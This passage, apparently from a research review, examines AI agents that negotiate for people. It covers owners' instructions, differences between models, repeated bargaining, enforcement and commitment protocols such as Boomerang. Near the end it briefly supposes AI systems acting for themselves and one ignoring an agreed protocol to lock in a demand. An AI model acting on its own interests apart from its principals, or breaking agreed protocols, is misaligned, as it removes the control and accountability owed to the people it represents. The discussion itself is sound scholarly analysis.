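Instructions can cause a breakdown even when the agents know all the facts. Suppose the seller's owner forbids any price below $20,500 and the buyer's owner forbids any price above $19,500. The agents could learn that the seller's true minimum is $18,000 and the buyer's true maximum is $22,000, and still have no deal that their instructions allow. To prevent this, the owners would need the information before writing the instructions, or the agents would need permission to check with them during the negotiation.

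Anthropic found that instructions mattered less in its office market. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less, and aggressive sellers got higher prices mainly because they had set higher asking prices. The choice of model had a larger effect. Claude Opus 4.5 sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Claude Haiku 4.5, in a market where the median price was $12, but Imas and colleagues found little difference between models. Instructions may have mattered more in the car experiment because its participants wrote and tested whole strategies, while Anthropic's participants gave their instructions in interviews of less than ten minutes.

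The developer also influences what an agent does with information. Liang and Xu found that, under the same instructions, buyers averaged 40 percent of the gains when both sides used an OpenAI model and 70 percent when both used one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law, which governs people who act for others, lacks adequate tools to deal with the "shadow principals" behind AI agents.

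Researchers could randomly choose whether the agent, its user or both receive the same verified fact. If breakdowns fell by the same amount in every group, it would matter much less who received the information.

### Stakes, repetition and enforcement

Unions, firms and litigants bargain under laws that can hold them to a settlement. AI negotiators that buy supplies for companies may be in a similar position. Liang and Xu note that Walmart already uses them for small contracts with thousands of suppliers. But Anthropic says the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that make deals for people do not yet exist. In its experiment, colleagues met in person to exchange mostly cheap goods, so they had little reason to break an agreement.

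Most of the AI experiments also lacked repeated bargaining. The negotiators that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested had no memory of earlier bargains, while a union and a firm usually bargain again. A developer whose model negotiates thousands of times a day might gain from a reputation for refusing low offers, even if each refusal loses a sale. Rivals could test a public model many times to learn what it accepts. They would then be less unsure how tough it is, but the developer would also have a reason to train it to refuse more.

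Rival AI systems acting for hostile states, or for themselves, might have no court to enforce their agreements. They could then face the commitment problem that Fearon describes in war, and fight even though both knew what they would lose by it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest conditional commitments for when institutions cannot enforce cooperation, but these work only if the systems can bind themselves.

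Binding commitments can also cause breakdowns. If each side can lock in a demand, each has a reason to do so first, and two systems that both lock in 70 percent of the gains can never agree. *Boomerang*, an online proposal for avoiding some of these races, would add a compulsory delay before a commitment becomes binding. At the end of the delay, each side could confirm or withdraw its commitment depending on what the others decided. This would not stop a system that ignored the protocol from locking in a demand.

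The human evidence therefore applies best to routine trade between firms that courts can hold to their contracts. To learn whether it extends further, researchers could run experiments in which AI negotiators can break their agreements, meet the same opponents again and lose something valuable when talks fail. If exchanging verified facts still prevented breakdowns under those conditions, the lack of a court would be less of an obstacle to agreement than we would expect from Fearon's argument.
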